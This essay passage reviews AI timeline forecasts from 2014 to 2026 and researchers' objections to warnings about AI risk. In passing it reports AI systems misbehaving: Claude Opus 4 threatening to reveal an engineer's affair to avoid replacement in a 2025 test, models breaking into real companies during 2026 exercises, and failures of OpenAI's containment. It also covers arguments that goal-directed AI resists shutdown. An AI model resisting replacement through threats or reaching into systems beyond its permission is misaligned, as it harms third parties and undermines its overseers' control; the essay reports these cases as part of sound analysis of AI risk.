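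The figures for the most-cited group have a different weakness because they come from only 29 people. Researchers who thought the question silly may not have bothered to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence "misguided". Müller and Bostrom therefore sent personal emails to 17 of the most-cited researchers who had not replied, pressing them to respond. Two did, and both expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median. That is mildly reassuring, but two replies are too few to show what the other 69 researchers thought.

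The medians also don't show how much the researchers disagreed. A few of the most-cited researchers gave very late years, which raised that group's mean year for a 50% chance of human-level AI to 2072. Hawking was right when he said in 2015 that researchers had no consensus.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions. An earlier poll described in their paper shows why they were cautious. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said it would never happen. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, but the results of the two polls differ enough to suggest that the answers depend heavily on the wording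 and on who is asked.

### The same year as Musk's deadline

Musk's outer deadline was November 2024. The typical researcher among the most cited gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by that year, so the shared date does not show that the experts agreed with him.

But someone who gives 2024 as the 10% year thinks there is a 90% chance that human-level AI will come later, whereas Musk's "10 years at most" was a latest date. He gave no probability, so nobody can tell how far he disagreed with the typical researcher. If he meant that human-level AI would exist within 10 years, he was nearly certain of something to which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance. If he meant only that the chance would be large enough to worry about by then, they may have agreed completely.

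The two dates are also for different events. Müller and Bostrom asked when AI would be able to do most jobs, while Musk was talking about danger. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that AI can be dangerous before it can do most jobs.

Human-level AI did not exist at the end of 2024, as anyone who gave it a 10% chance by then should have expected. This is very little evidence about the quality of the forecast, just as one dry day is little evidence about a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of rain. A researcher who held the median dates and learned only that human-level AI had not arrived would have lowered the chance of its arriving by 2050 from 50% to 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lie between 2024 and 2050. Real researchers learned much more than that, and some of the best-known ones moved their dates much closer.

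### The people who made the argument expected a longer wait

Musk's email replied to Lanier's talk on Edge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had worked on the danger from AI for years, responded to the same conversation in November 2014. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, denied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* that he and his colleagues thought AI progress was exponential or that human-level AI was likely to be about 20 years away. He and Bostrom put more probability on later years than the most-cited researchers did. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book three months earlier, but his dates did not come from Bostrom.

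Muehlhauser wanted safety work to start at once because he thought it would take several decades. In December, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he cited an analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts which suggested that models and trend analyses tend to be more accurate than expert opinion. But trends in computer hardware were not enough to predict the date of human-level AI, because it also depended on breakthroughs in algorithms, whose timing nobody could predict. He advised readers to be sceptical of confident claims that human-level AI was either near or far away.

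That advice has held up better than his own expectations. He wrote that he did not think AGI was likely "in the next decade or two". AGI did not arrive in the first decade, and the second ends in November 2034. If human-level AI arrives before the end of the 2020s, as some leading researchers now expect, Muehlhauser and Bostrom's estimates will have been further off than those of the researchers they thought too optimistic.

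### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, distrusted Bostrom's figures and arranged a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its fellows, an honour for researchers who have made major contributions, usually over ten years or more. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

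| Answer | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | To March 2026 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | After March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | |

All 80 respondents were right about the first ten years. Etzioni thought his results refuted Bostrom's, but Dafoe and Russell correctly replied, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the two polls were consistent. In the earlier survey, the typical researcher among the most cited gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2050 and that superintelligence would follow within another thirty years. Such a researcher would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Russell, who had joined Hawking in the first warning of 2014, chose that answer.

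Etzioni's format also gave the fellows no way to express uncertainty. A fellow whose best guess was forty years, but who saw a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten, had to tick the same box as one who saw no chance of it that soon. So the 0% in the first row doesn't mean the fellows thought superintelligence by 2026 was impossible.

### What DeepMind's founders said

Musk had written that people could not appreciate the speed of progress without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind. DeepMind's three founders, who had as much exposure to it as anyone, publicly gave much later dates than he did.

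Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote *General Purpose Learning Machines* in response to Edge's annual question, which that year was about machines that think. They wrote that some people had become too optimistic and were predicting that human-level AI might be just around the corner. "It's not," they added. They thought the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which points to between 2040 and 2045.

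Demis Hassabis went further when he spoke alone. He told Ahmed of the BBC, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*, that the concerns Musk and Hawking had raised were valid and that people should debate them immediately, "decades before" AI had any power worth worrying about. At a news conference, he said the world was "many, many decades away" from any technology "that we need to worry about", according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. On 4 November 2015, he told an audience at the British Museum that human-level AI was "many decades away", as Bell (2015) reported in *Will smart machines out-create us?* He added that he had discussed the subject at length with Hawking, who had seemed "quite reassured" by DeepMind's approach rather than by any date.

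In October 2016, Mustafa Suleyman said that people were "many decades away" from AI replacing workers on a large scale (Vanian, *Google Artificial Intelligence Guru Says A.I. Won't Kill Jobs*, 2016). Two months later, he said general AI was at least a couple of decades away (Android Authority, *DeepMind CEO*, 2016).

Shane Legg had a much earlier date. He wrote on his blog in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. That date was only thirteen years away when he signed the statement about a generation of researchers. Perhaps the three founders chose a phrase vague enough for all of them to sign, but a reader would not have guessed Legg's date from it.

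There is no sign that Hassabis was hiding an earlier estimate. The most-cited researchers had also given even odds of human-level AI by a date more than thirty years away. Google, which owned DeepMind, did have an interest in a distant date, since a distant danger needs no regulation yet, and Hassabis told Ahmed that it was "much too early" to think about regulation.

Hassabis's claim that worrying technology was "many, many decades" away has clearly failed. The phrase can hardly mean fewer than four decades, which would be 2055. In September 2026 he, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their launch essay named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns. Musk's figure of ten years was a much better guide to when people would need to worry.

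Suleyman's forecast about jobs has held up so far, and his minimum of a couple of decades for general AI runs until December 2036.

In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years had been how effective transformers were for language. A program could learn language from the internet without acting in the real world or in a simulation. Hassabis and Musk both had inside knowledge of DeepMind's game-playing programs, but it had been little help to either of them in foreseeing how AI would develop.

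### Their dates in 2026

In the same conversation Hassabis said he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, so between late 2028 and late 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him as saying: "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

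Legg divides AGI into stages. *Minimal AGI* can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2028. *Full AGI* can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. He would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams of people then searched for months without finding a weak point. Constantin reported that in September 2026 Legg thought it was premature to say that AGI had arrived.

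Legg's date has barely moved in fifteen years, while Hassabis's is now decades earlier than it was. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that Legg's standard of typical human performance is lower than the one he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier. The complaint has some force, since a forecaster can keep almost any date by lowering the standard, but Legg says openly that the full version of AGI will take longer.

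Early dates attract investors, so people who run AI companies now have a reason to give them. Hassabis said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that raising money might be one motive. His own margin of a year either way was narrow, given how much his estimate had changed.

A panel with less at stake gives a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five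 times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Because these dates are conditional, even 2050 is a little too early as a summary. Taken together, the median expert's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), reaching 50% only in about 2057.

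The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The institute also asked how long the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would be by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecast was probably too cautious, since AI nearly reached it within three weeks, but software is the field where AI has advanced fastest, and the panel's definition covers every office job.

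*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

### Who looks closer?

By December 2026 nobody had built human-level AI by any of the stricter definitions, so most of these dates are still open.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Position in December 2026 |
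|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | Open; looks good for minimal AGI |
| Most-cited researchers, 2013 | AI that can do most professions | 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050 | Open; probably somewhat late |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Later than the researchers' dates | Open; probably too late |
| Hassabis, 2015 | Technology to worry about | About 2055 or later | Wrong |
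| Hassabis, 2015 | Human-level AI | About 2055 or later | Open, but he has abandoned it |
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence | None before March 2026; most said after March 2041 | Right so far |
| Suleyman, 2016 | General AI | December 2036 or later | Open |

Legg's date looks closest if human-level AI means matching a typical person at mental work. In some fields AI is already far beyond that level. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. But people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, and a system would have to do both itself to pass Hassabis's test of rediscovering general relativity.

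The most-cited researchers' estimate of 2050 is easier to defend under the survey's definition, because "most human professions" includes nurses, cooks and electricians, and robots are well behind programs that work with text. Müller and Bostrom later regretted not saying whether they meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. The choice could change the date by years.

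If AI does reach that standard in 2029, the typical researcher in the most-cited group will have given it about an 18% chance of doing so by then, assuming the probability rose evenly between 2024 and 2050. That would be a surprise, but events given an 18% chance should happen nearly one time in five. Hassabis said "many decades", which gave his listeners no indication that it might happen so soon.

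## What did researchers object to in the warnings, and do the objections hold?

Some AI researchers thought the warnings were mistaken regardless of their dates. Many of their objections appeared on Edge, first in the eighteen replies to Lanier's talk of November 2014, then in January 2015, in nearly 200 people's answers to the site's annual question, which was about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collects extracts from 32 of those answers, all by computer scientists and software engineers, who disagree about almost everything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". Steve Omohundro, a former professor of computer science, expected most advanced systems to stop people from turning them off unless designers took great care.

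The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments. The physicist Lee Smolin, whom MIRI quotes, was puzzled that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that prediction. Stuart Russell complained in his reply on Edge, "Of Myths and Moonshine", that many contributors were answering the weak arguments and ignoring the substantial ones. Some of the objections were good, though, and a few have held up better than the conclusions people drew from them.

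### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview early in 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". His reasoning was that people may one day crowd Mars and die of its pollution, but nobody can usefully do anything about that now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. By December he was using Alpha Centauri instead of Mars in the comparison, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015).

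Ng claimed that the danger was centuries away and that early work on it would be wasted. He had one good piece of evidence for the first claim. Translation programs had processed nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, yet they translated much worse than people, who could read only a small fraction of that text in a lifetime. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that better algorithms were needed, but he had no evidence that finding them would take centuries. About two years later, Google researchers published the transformer, which they had designed for translation.

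MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives a reply that works even if the danger is remote. Learning that human-level AI is 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe version were 250 years away. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell later compared the situation to planning to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what they would breathe when they got there. This is closer to the real situation than the comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

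The claim that the danger was centuries away has proved wrong, at least for danger in general. AI models broke into real companies in July 2026. They acted without malice, so Ng could still say that no program has turned evil.

His claim about wasted work is partly right. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, and little of that work has been used to make today's language models safe. Researchers who worked with the weak systems of the time did better. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs, some of them on Atari games, by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Companies later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions. Researchers could therefore do useful work early, but it was hard to predict which work would be useful.

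### A baby with a stuffed toy

Brooks, who had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, objected that people were mistaking performance for competence. For example, a program might correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. If a person can do that, we can reasonably infer that they also know that babies cry and that the toy is not alive, but the program can only produce the label. Brooks compared expecting human-level AI from such a program to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives would arrive soon.

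Brooks made a similar point about his own products in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which came out three days before Lanier's talk. When a Roomba detects the sound of dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise stops. This behavior looks purposeful, but the Roomba doesn't know that people exist, let alone that they have anything to do with the dirt. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

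Brooks supported this with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and forecasters had tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Brooks took this to show that "no one knows, they just guess", and then told everybody to relax. Sotala pointed out, in a comment that MIRI quotes, that if nobody knows, people should not be too confident in either direction.

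Brooks's own essay for Edge gives a good example of why not. Deep learning depends on backpropagation, a method for adjusting the connections in a network, but thirty years passed between the two, and during that time many researchers were sure that backpropagation had no future.

Brooks's distinction still holds in 2026. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models do not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anyone who inferred from the proof that AI could do an employee's job would be making the mistake Brooks described.

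AI turned out to need less competence to be dangerous than Brooks thought. He wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and a deep understanding of humans to outwit them. The models that attacked real companies in 2026 had no hands and did not need to outwit anyone in conversation. If the charitable explanation is right, and the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise, they were dangerous because they understood the world poorly, which Brooks had treated as a reason to feel safe.

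### Does a clever machine want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote on Edge that people who feared AI were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Natural selection gave humans both intelligence and an urge to beat their rivals, so people expect the two to go together. Pinker argued that intelligence does not require that urge, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

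Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, agreed. He said in City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* that the will to dominate was "a very human one (and only for certain humans)". He added in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed a survival instinct. The philosopher John Searle went further in a review of Bostrom's book, arguing that a machine without consciousness can't have real motives, including malicious ones.

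Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI was glad that Pinker separated intelligence from goals, because Bostrom does too. Muehlhauser shared the worry behind Bostrom's paperclip example, that even a machine with no interest in power, whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, has a reason to take computers and to stop people from turning it off.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had written on Edge that he couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser answered that if somebody changes a machine's goal, the machine will stop working towards its current goal, so the change is a disaster as judged by the current goal.

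Searle's point about consciousness makes no difference to this argument. MIRI used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess, since it was not conscious of anything, but it did not need consciousness to beat Kasparov.

Russell wrote that, with an AI system, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." If a system controls *n* quantities but its designers score it on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extremes, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. For example, a program that runs a farm might control the amounts of water, fertiliser and pesticide but be scored only on the size of the harvest. If every extra litre of water adds even one grain, the program will drain the river, which its owners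 care about but left out of the score.

In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker called such stories self-refuting. He argued that they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant.

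Neither part of this reply has held up well. Companies do test their models, but the break-ins of July 2026 happened during tests. A system can also recognise a danger and continue anyway, as Claude Mythos 5 did when Anthropic gave it the edited transcript.

LeCun had a better reply in an online debate with Russell in 2019. Russell argued that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that engineers would have to be unbelievably stupid to leave out safeguards. His first point is weak, because a robot could do damage before the coffee arrives. His second shifts the debate from what goals machines would have to the much more useful question of whether engineers can build safeguards that work.

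Later evidence supports both sides in part. Pinker and LeCun were right that intelligence alone does not produce a desire to rule. In the July incidents, Claude was only trying to solve the exercise it had been given. But trying to solve it led Claude to get into other people's computers, as Russell and Muehlhauser would have expected.

A test that Anthropic described in 2025 also gives some evidence of self-protection. Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result shows what such a model can do under pressure, not what it usually does. The result counts against LeCun's claim that only evolution produces anything like a survival instinct, though the model may have picked up the behaviour from the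 writing of humans, who did evolve.

### Is the danger in the drone or in the program?

Lanier asked his audience to imagine a cheap drone that anyone can print at home and that kills people. He thought it made no difference whether teenagers or terrorists made thousands of them or an AI took over the printers and did the same. In his view, the danger comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and the drones would be just as deadly if they flew at random. He therefore considered talk of AI a distraction from the hard political problem of how to stop people from doing harm with such devices.

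MIRI replied that this was like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators. Chimpanzees have good hands too.

The war in Ukraine partly supports Lanier's view. Small armed drones have killed many people there, mostly with a human pilot choosing the target, and a government that worried only about the software would have missed most of the danger. But software matters more than he allowed, because it determines whether a drone can still hit its target after jamming cuts the radio link.

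Kelly had written on Edge that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. MIRI pointed to Knight Capital, a US trading firm. In 2012, faulty code in its trading programs made millions of unwanted trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million, about $163,000 a second. The programs needed no special "actuator" to do this harm, only an ordinary connection to the stock market.

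Pinker made a related objection, that an AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people worked to give it control of machinery. That is true, but people do connect AI to computers, bank accounts and factories, because it is more useful that way. Lanier's advice to control dangerous devices is good, and for biological weapons it may be the best available, since a plan for a virus harms nobody until someone makes the virus. But following it does not remove the need to control the AI as well.

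Lanier also thought the talk of superhuman machines was harmful in itself. Every few years, he said, researchers promise too much, investors lose patience, and the resulting "AI winter" ruins careers. LeCun shared this fear and wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. The worry was reasonable, but no winter followed the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

### Small steps

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the pioneers of deep learning, objected to the idea of a sudden breakthrough. "It's not like somebody found some magical recipe suddenly," he told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. He said each impressive result came from years of small improvements, including dull ones such as more data and faster computers. He also doubted that AI could improve itself at a runaway pace, because programs learned very slowly, from millions of examples and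 in one specialised task.

The founders of Vicarious, which Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI, took the same view. They said in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) that artificial superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident". The magazine concluded that the company was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. That seems inconsistent with Musk's email, in which he credited the leading companies with "great steps to ensure safety". He may have been thinking of DeepMind, whose founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google.

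A speaker in the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015) did not expect advances in AI to catch the industry by surprise, and quoted the ancient philosopher Epictetus, "No great thing is ever created suddenly." Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the machine intelligence company Numenta, said in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) that there would be no intelligence explosion and that people could "easily change direction" if a new threat appeared.

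The idea that machine intelligence would arrive suddenly had come from inside the field. The Conversation quotes Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1967 that people would go from having no experience with serious machine intelligence to having "a very intelligent machine" in about a month.

Bengio has been closer to the truth than Solomonoff so far. AI's abilities have grown step by step, with no sudden jump to superintelligence. But the objection from Hawkins and the founders of Vicarious also depended on small steps giving people plenty of warning, and this has not held up as well. At the pace METR measured, the software tasks that AI can complete become five to eight times longer in a year. Even people who followed the field closely were surprised. Bengio suggested testing whether a machine understood language by having it read a paragraph and answer any question about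 it as reasonably as a person would. In January 2016 he thought that was still far off, but chatbots could do it well by 2023.

Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, expected growth to slow for a different reason. He wrote on Edge that exponential growth usually levels off at about the time people notice it, and "the extreme hopes and fears disappear". That is true of most technologies, but it had not happened in AI twelve years later.

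Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made the most precise argument about self-improvement. In an essay that MIRI extracts, he split an intelligence explosion into four steps, which a system would have to repeat:

1. It experiments on the world.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that spare it impossibly long calculations.
3. It designs new algorithms and new computing machinery.
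4. It gives these creations the freedom and resources to do the same in turn.

Dietterich thought the first three steps were harmless and knew of no system that had done the fourth. He could not rule out an explosion if one did, so he wanted engineers to limit the resources a system can pass to what it designs. He thought this would be easy, because engineers impose such limits every day when they test new devices.

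He was right to take the problem seriously, and he picked a sensible place to intervene. But "easy" was too optimistic. The limits engineers set are only as good as the software that enforces them, as OpenAI's containment failures in July and September 2026 showed, though the models involved were not building successors.

Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote a leading AI textbook with Russell, doubted that an intelligence explosion would matter as much as people feared. He had spent an hour reading the news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster would also have failed. Some problems can't be solved with more intelligence, either because the world is too complicated or because no computer could ever finish the calculation. This is a fair objection to claims about how much a superintelligence could help people, but it is less reassuring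 about the harm one could do, since intelligence solves some problems quite well, including how to break into a computer.

### Rutherford's moonshine

In his reply on Edge, Russell argued against Brooks that the gap between an expert's "impossible" and the idea that makes the thing possible may last hours, not centuries. He took his title from Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. In March 1939 Szilard saw uranium release the neutrons he needed, and he had very little doubt that "the world was headed for grief".

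The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about his own subject, but not that Brooks was wrong about his. Physicists have also said for seventy years that fusion power is not close, and they have been right, but nobody tells stories about that. Choosing examples only from experts' famous failures makes experts seem less reliable than they are.

The gap of only hours between Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea is also misleading. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he didn't know which element would work, and the first atomic bomb exploded almost twelve years later. Rutherford was also roughly right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he judged the future by them. Ng did the same with the software of 2015 when he said that he saw no realistic path from it to a dangerous AI.

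However, Russell's analogy only had to support "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", and for that it is enough that confident dismissals sometimes fail. If they fail even one time in twenty, someone who heard Brooks say "centuries" in 2014, and had nothing else to go on, should have kept a 5% chance that he was wrong. That chance would easily justify paying a few dozen people to study the problem, though not panic. Russell asked for little more. He thought regulating basic research was neither feasible nor sensible, and wanted researchers to aim for intelligence that is provably in line with human values instead of pure intelligence.

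Later events have supported Russell's view. The transformer appeared less than three years after his reply, and the break-ins happened less than twelve years after it. He could not have known that either would happen, and his argument did not depend on them.

### Who counted as an AI researcher?

Newspapers' favorite objection was that the speakers were not AI researchers. Brooks wrote that the people raising the alarm were "in tech but not AI". Popular Science contrasted Musk, Gates and Hawking with "genuine A.I. researchers", who were not worried about superintelligence taking them by surprise.

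The objection that the warnings came from people outside AI research doesn't address their argument, since a physicist can repeat a sound argument as well as a computer scientist can. It also described the field incompletely, because the AI researcher Stuart Russell had co-written Hawking's first warning.

In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a list of AI researchers who did take the danger seriously. He included only highly cited professors and respected industry scientists who had made strong public statements about extreme risk or an early singularity. He found ten living researchers and added Alan Turing and Irving Good. One of the ten was Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program. Sutton had told a conference that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving within the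 audience's lifetimes and that it "will not be under our control". Another was David McAllester, who recalled asking John McCarthy, who named the field, when human-level AI would come and being told between five and five hundred years.

The list does not show how common such views were, because Alexander went looking for people who held them. Not all of those people were alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace people and welcomed it. But the list does refute the claim that no real expert was worried.

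Alexander also thought the press had exaggerated the disagreement. The sceptics said that human-level AI was nowhere near, that a ban on research would be foolish, and that a few people might as well start thinking about the problem. The worried researchers said much the same. What they really disagreed about was whether the work could wait. Several of the best-known sceptics had indeed said things that would have fitted a different headline:

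| Researcher | Against the alarm | For taking the danger seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars | Did not object to committees on killer robots, but did not want to sit on one |
| Yann LeCun | Thought the singularity so remote that people could write science fiction about it | Wanted AI ethics panels, like the bioethics panels of the 1970s |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Did not think people would lose control of AI | Thought even a small chance of it was worth time and effort |
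| Dileep George, Vicarious | Blamed "media hype" | Contributed to the open letter on AI research |
| Yoshua Bengio | Called the machines of 2016 "dumb" | "We ought to be talking about these things" |

Ng's remark about committees comes from Fortune (2016), and George wrote about the letter in *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* (2016). Horvitz had also asked how an engineer would design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself, which suggests he didn't think the danger was imaginary.

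The sceptics in the table disagreed with one another. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum discussion from the time, points out that Ng thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio approved of long-term work on safety. One participant in the discussion warned against putting any of them on a "side".

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London shows how this sorting went wrong, since a person can be more hopeful than Hawking and still think the danger is real. After Hawking's BBC interview, Ingram, writing for the college, presented Shanahan as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". But Shanahan was on Alexander's list. The publisher of the book he was finishing, *The Technological Singularity*, describes the singularity as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. Shanahan also thought the step from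 human-level AI to superintelligence could be very rapid.

Sherman cited five people as saying that the worries were overblown, but two of them did not work on AI. David Autor, an economist, was writing about jobs, and Deborah Johnson, an ethicist, was writing about who is responsible for what a drone does. Neither passage addresses Hawking's warning. If Musk was not qualified to raise the alarm, it is hard to see why an economist's remarks on employment should have reassured anyone.

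### Bengio changes his mind

Of the sceptics, Bengio has changed his view the most. In January 2016 he told Knight that he was less worried about computers taking over the world than about misuse, such as military AI and advertising clever enough to manipulate people. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, began warning that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. He still holds his earlier concerns, and argues that people do not have to choose between addressing AI's present harms and its possible future ones.

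In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build "non-agentic" AI, meaning AI that does not pursue goals of its own. Russell and Omohundro argued that the danger comes from behaviour that helps with almost any goal. If they are right, a system without goals should avoid that danger. Bengio hopes to use such AI to check other AI systems.

Neither his earlier calm nor his later change of mind proves whether the warnings of 2014 were right. But his change of mind is better evidence than most, because he had said beforehand what machines could not do, and they then did it. LeCun looked at much the same progress and was still unconvinced in 2019.

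In October 2025 Bengio told Fortune (2025) that major risks from AI could start to appear in five to ten years, the same figures Musk had used eleven years before. He said that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction would be unacceptable, and that people should prepare in case the risks came sooner. Nine months later, the models broke into real companies.

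## How much weight should a famous person's date carry?

In November 2014 nobody could check Musk's five- and ten-year timeframes against events, so readers had to judge the forecast by its author and his reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), from six months earlier, could have helped them because it examined how reliable past forecasts about AI had been.

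Two researchers from MIRI had searched the internet for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging, and their standard deviation was 26 years even excluding dates after 2100. The forecasts that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. That is suspicious, because people in 1990 should have expected a wait twenty years shorter than people in 1970 did, if both were predicting the same event. Twenty years is also a convenient distance, near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember to check. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that there is little evidence that forecasters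 habitually place AI about twenty years away. Most of the forecasts date from the same two decades, so their similarity is not surprising.

Even the longer period in Musk's email was shorter than the usual 15 to 25 years. Gates's "few decades" is closer to that range.

### An error in the spreadsheet

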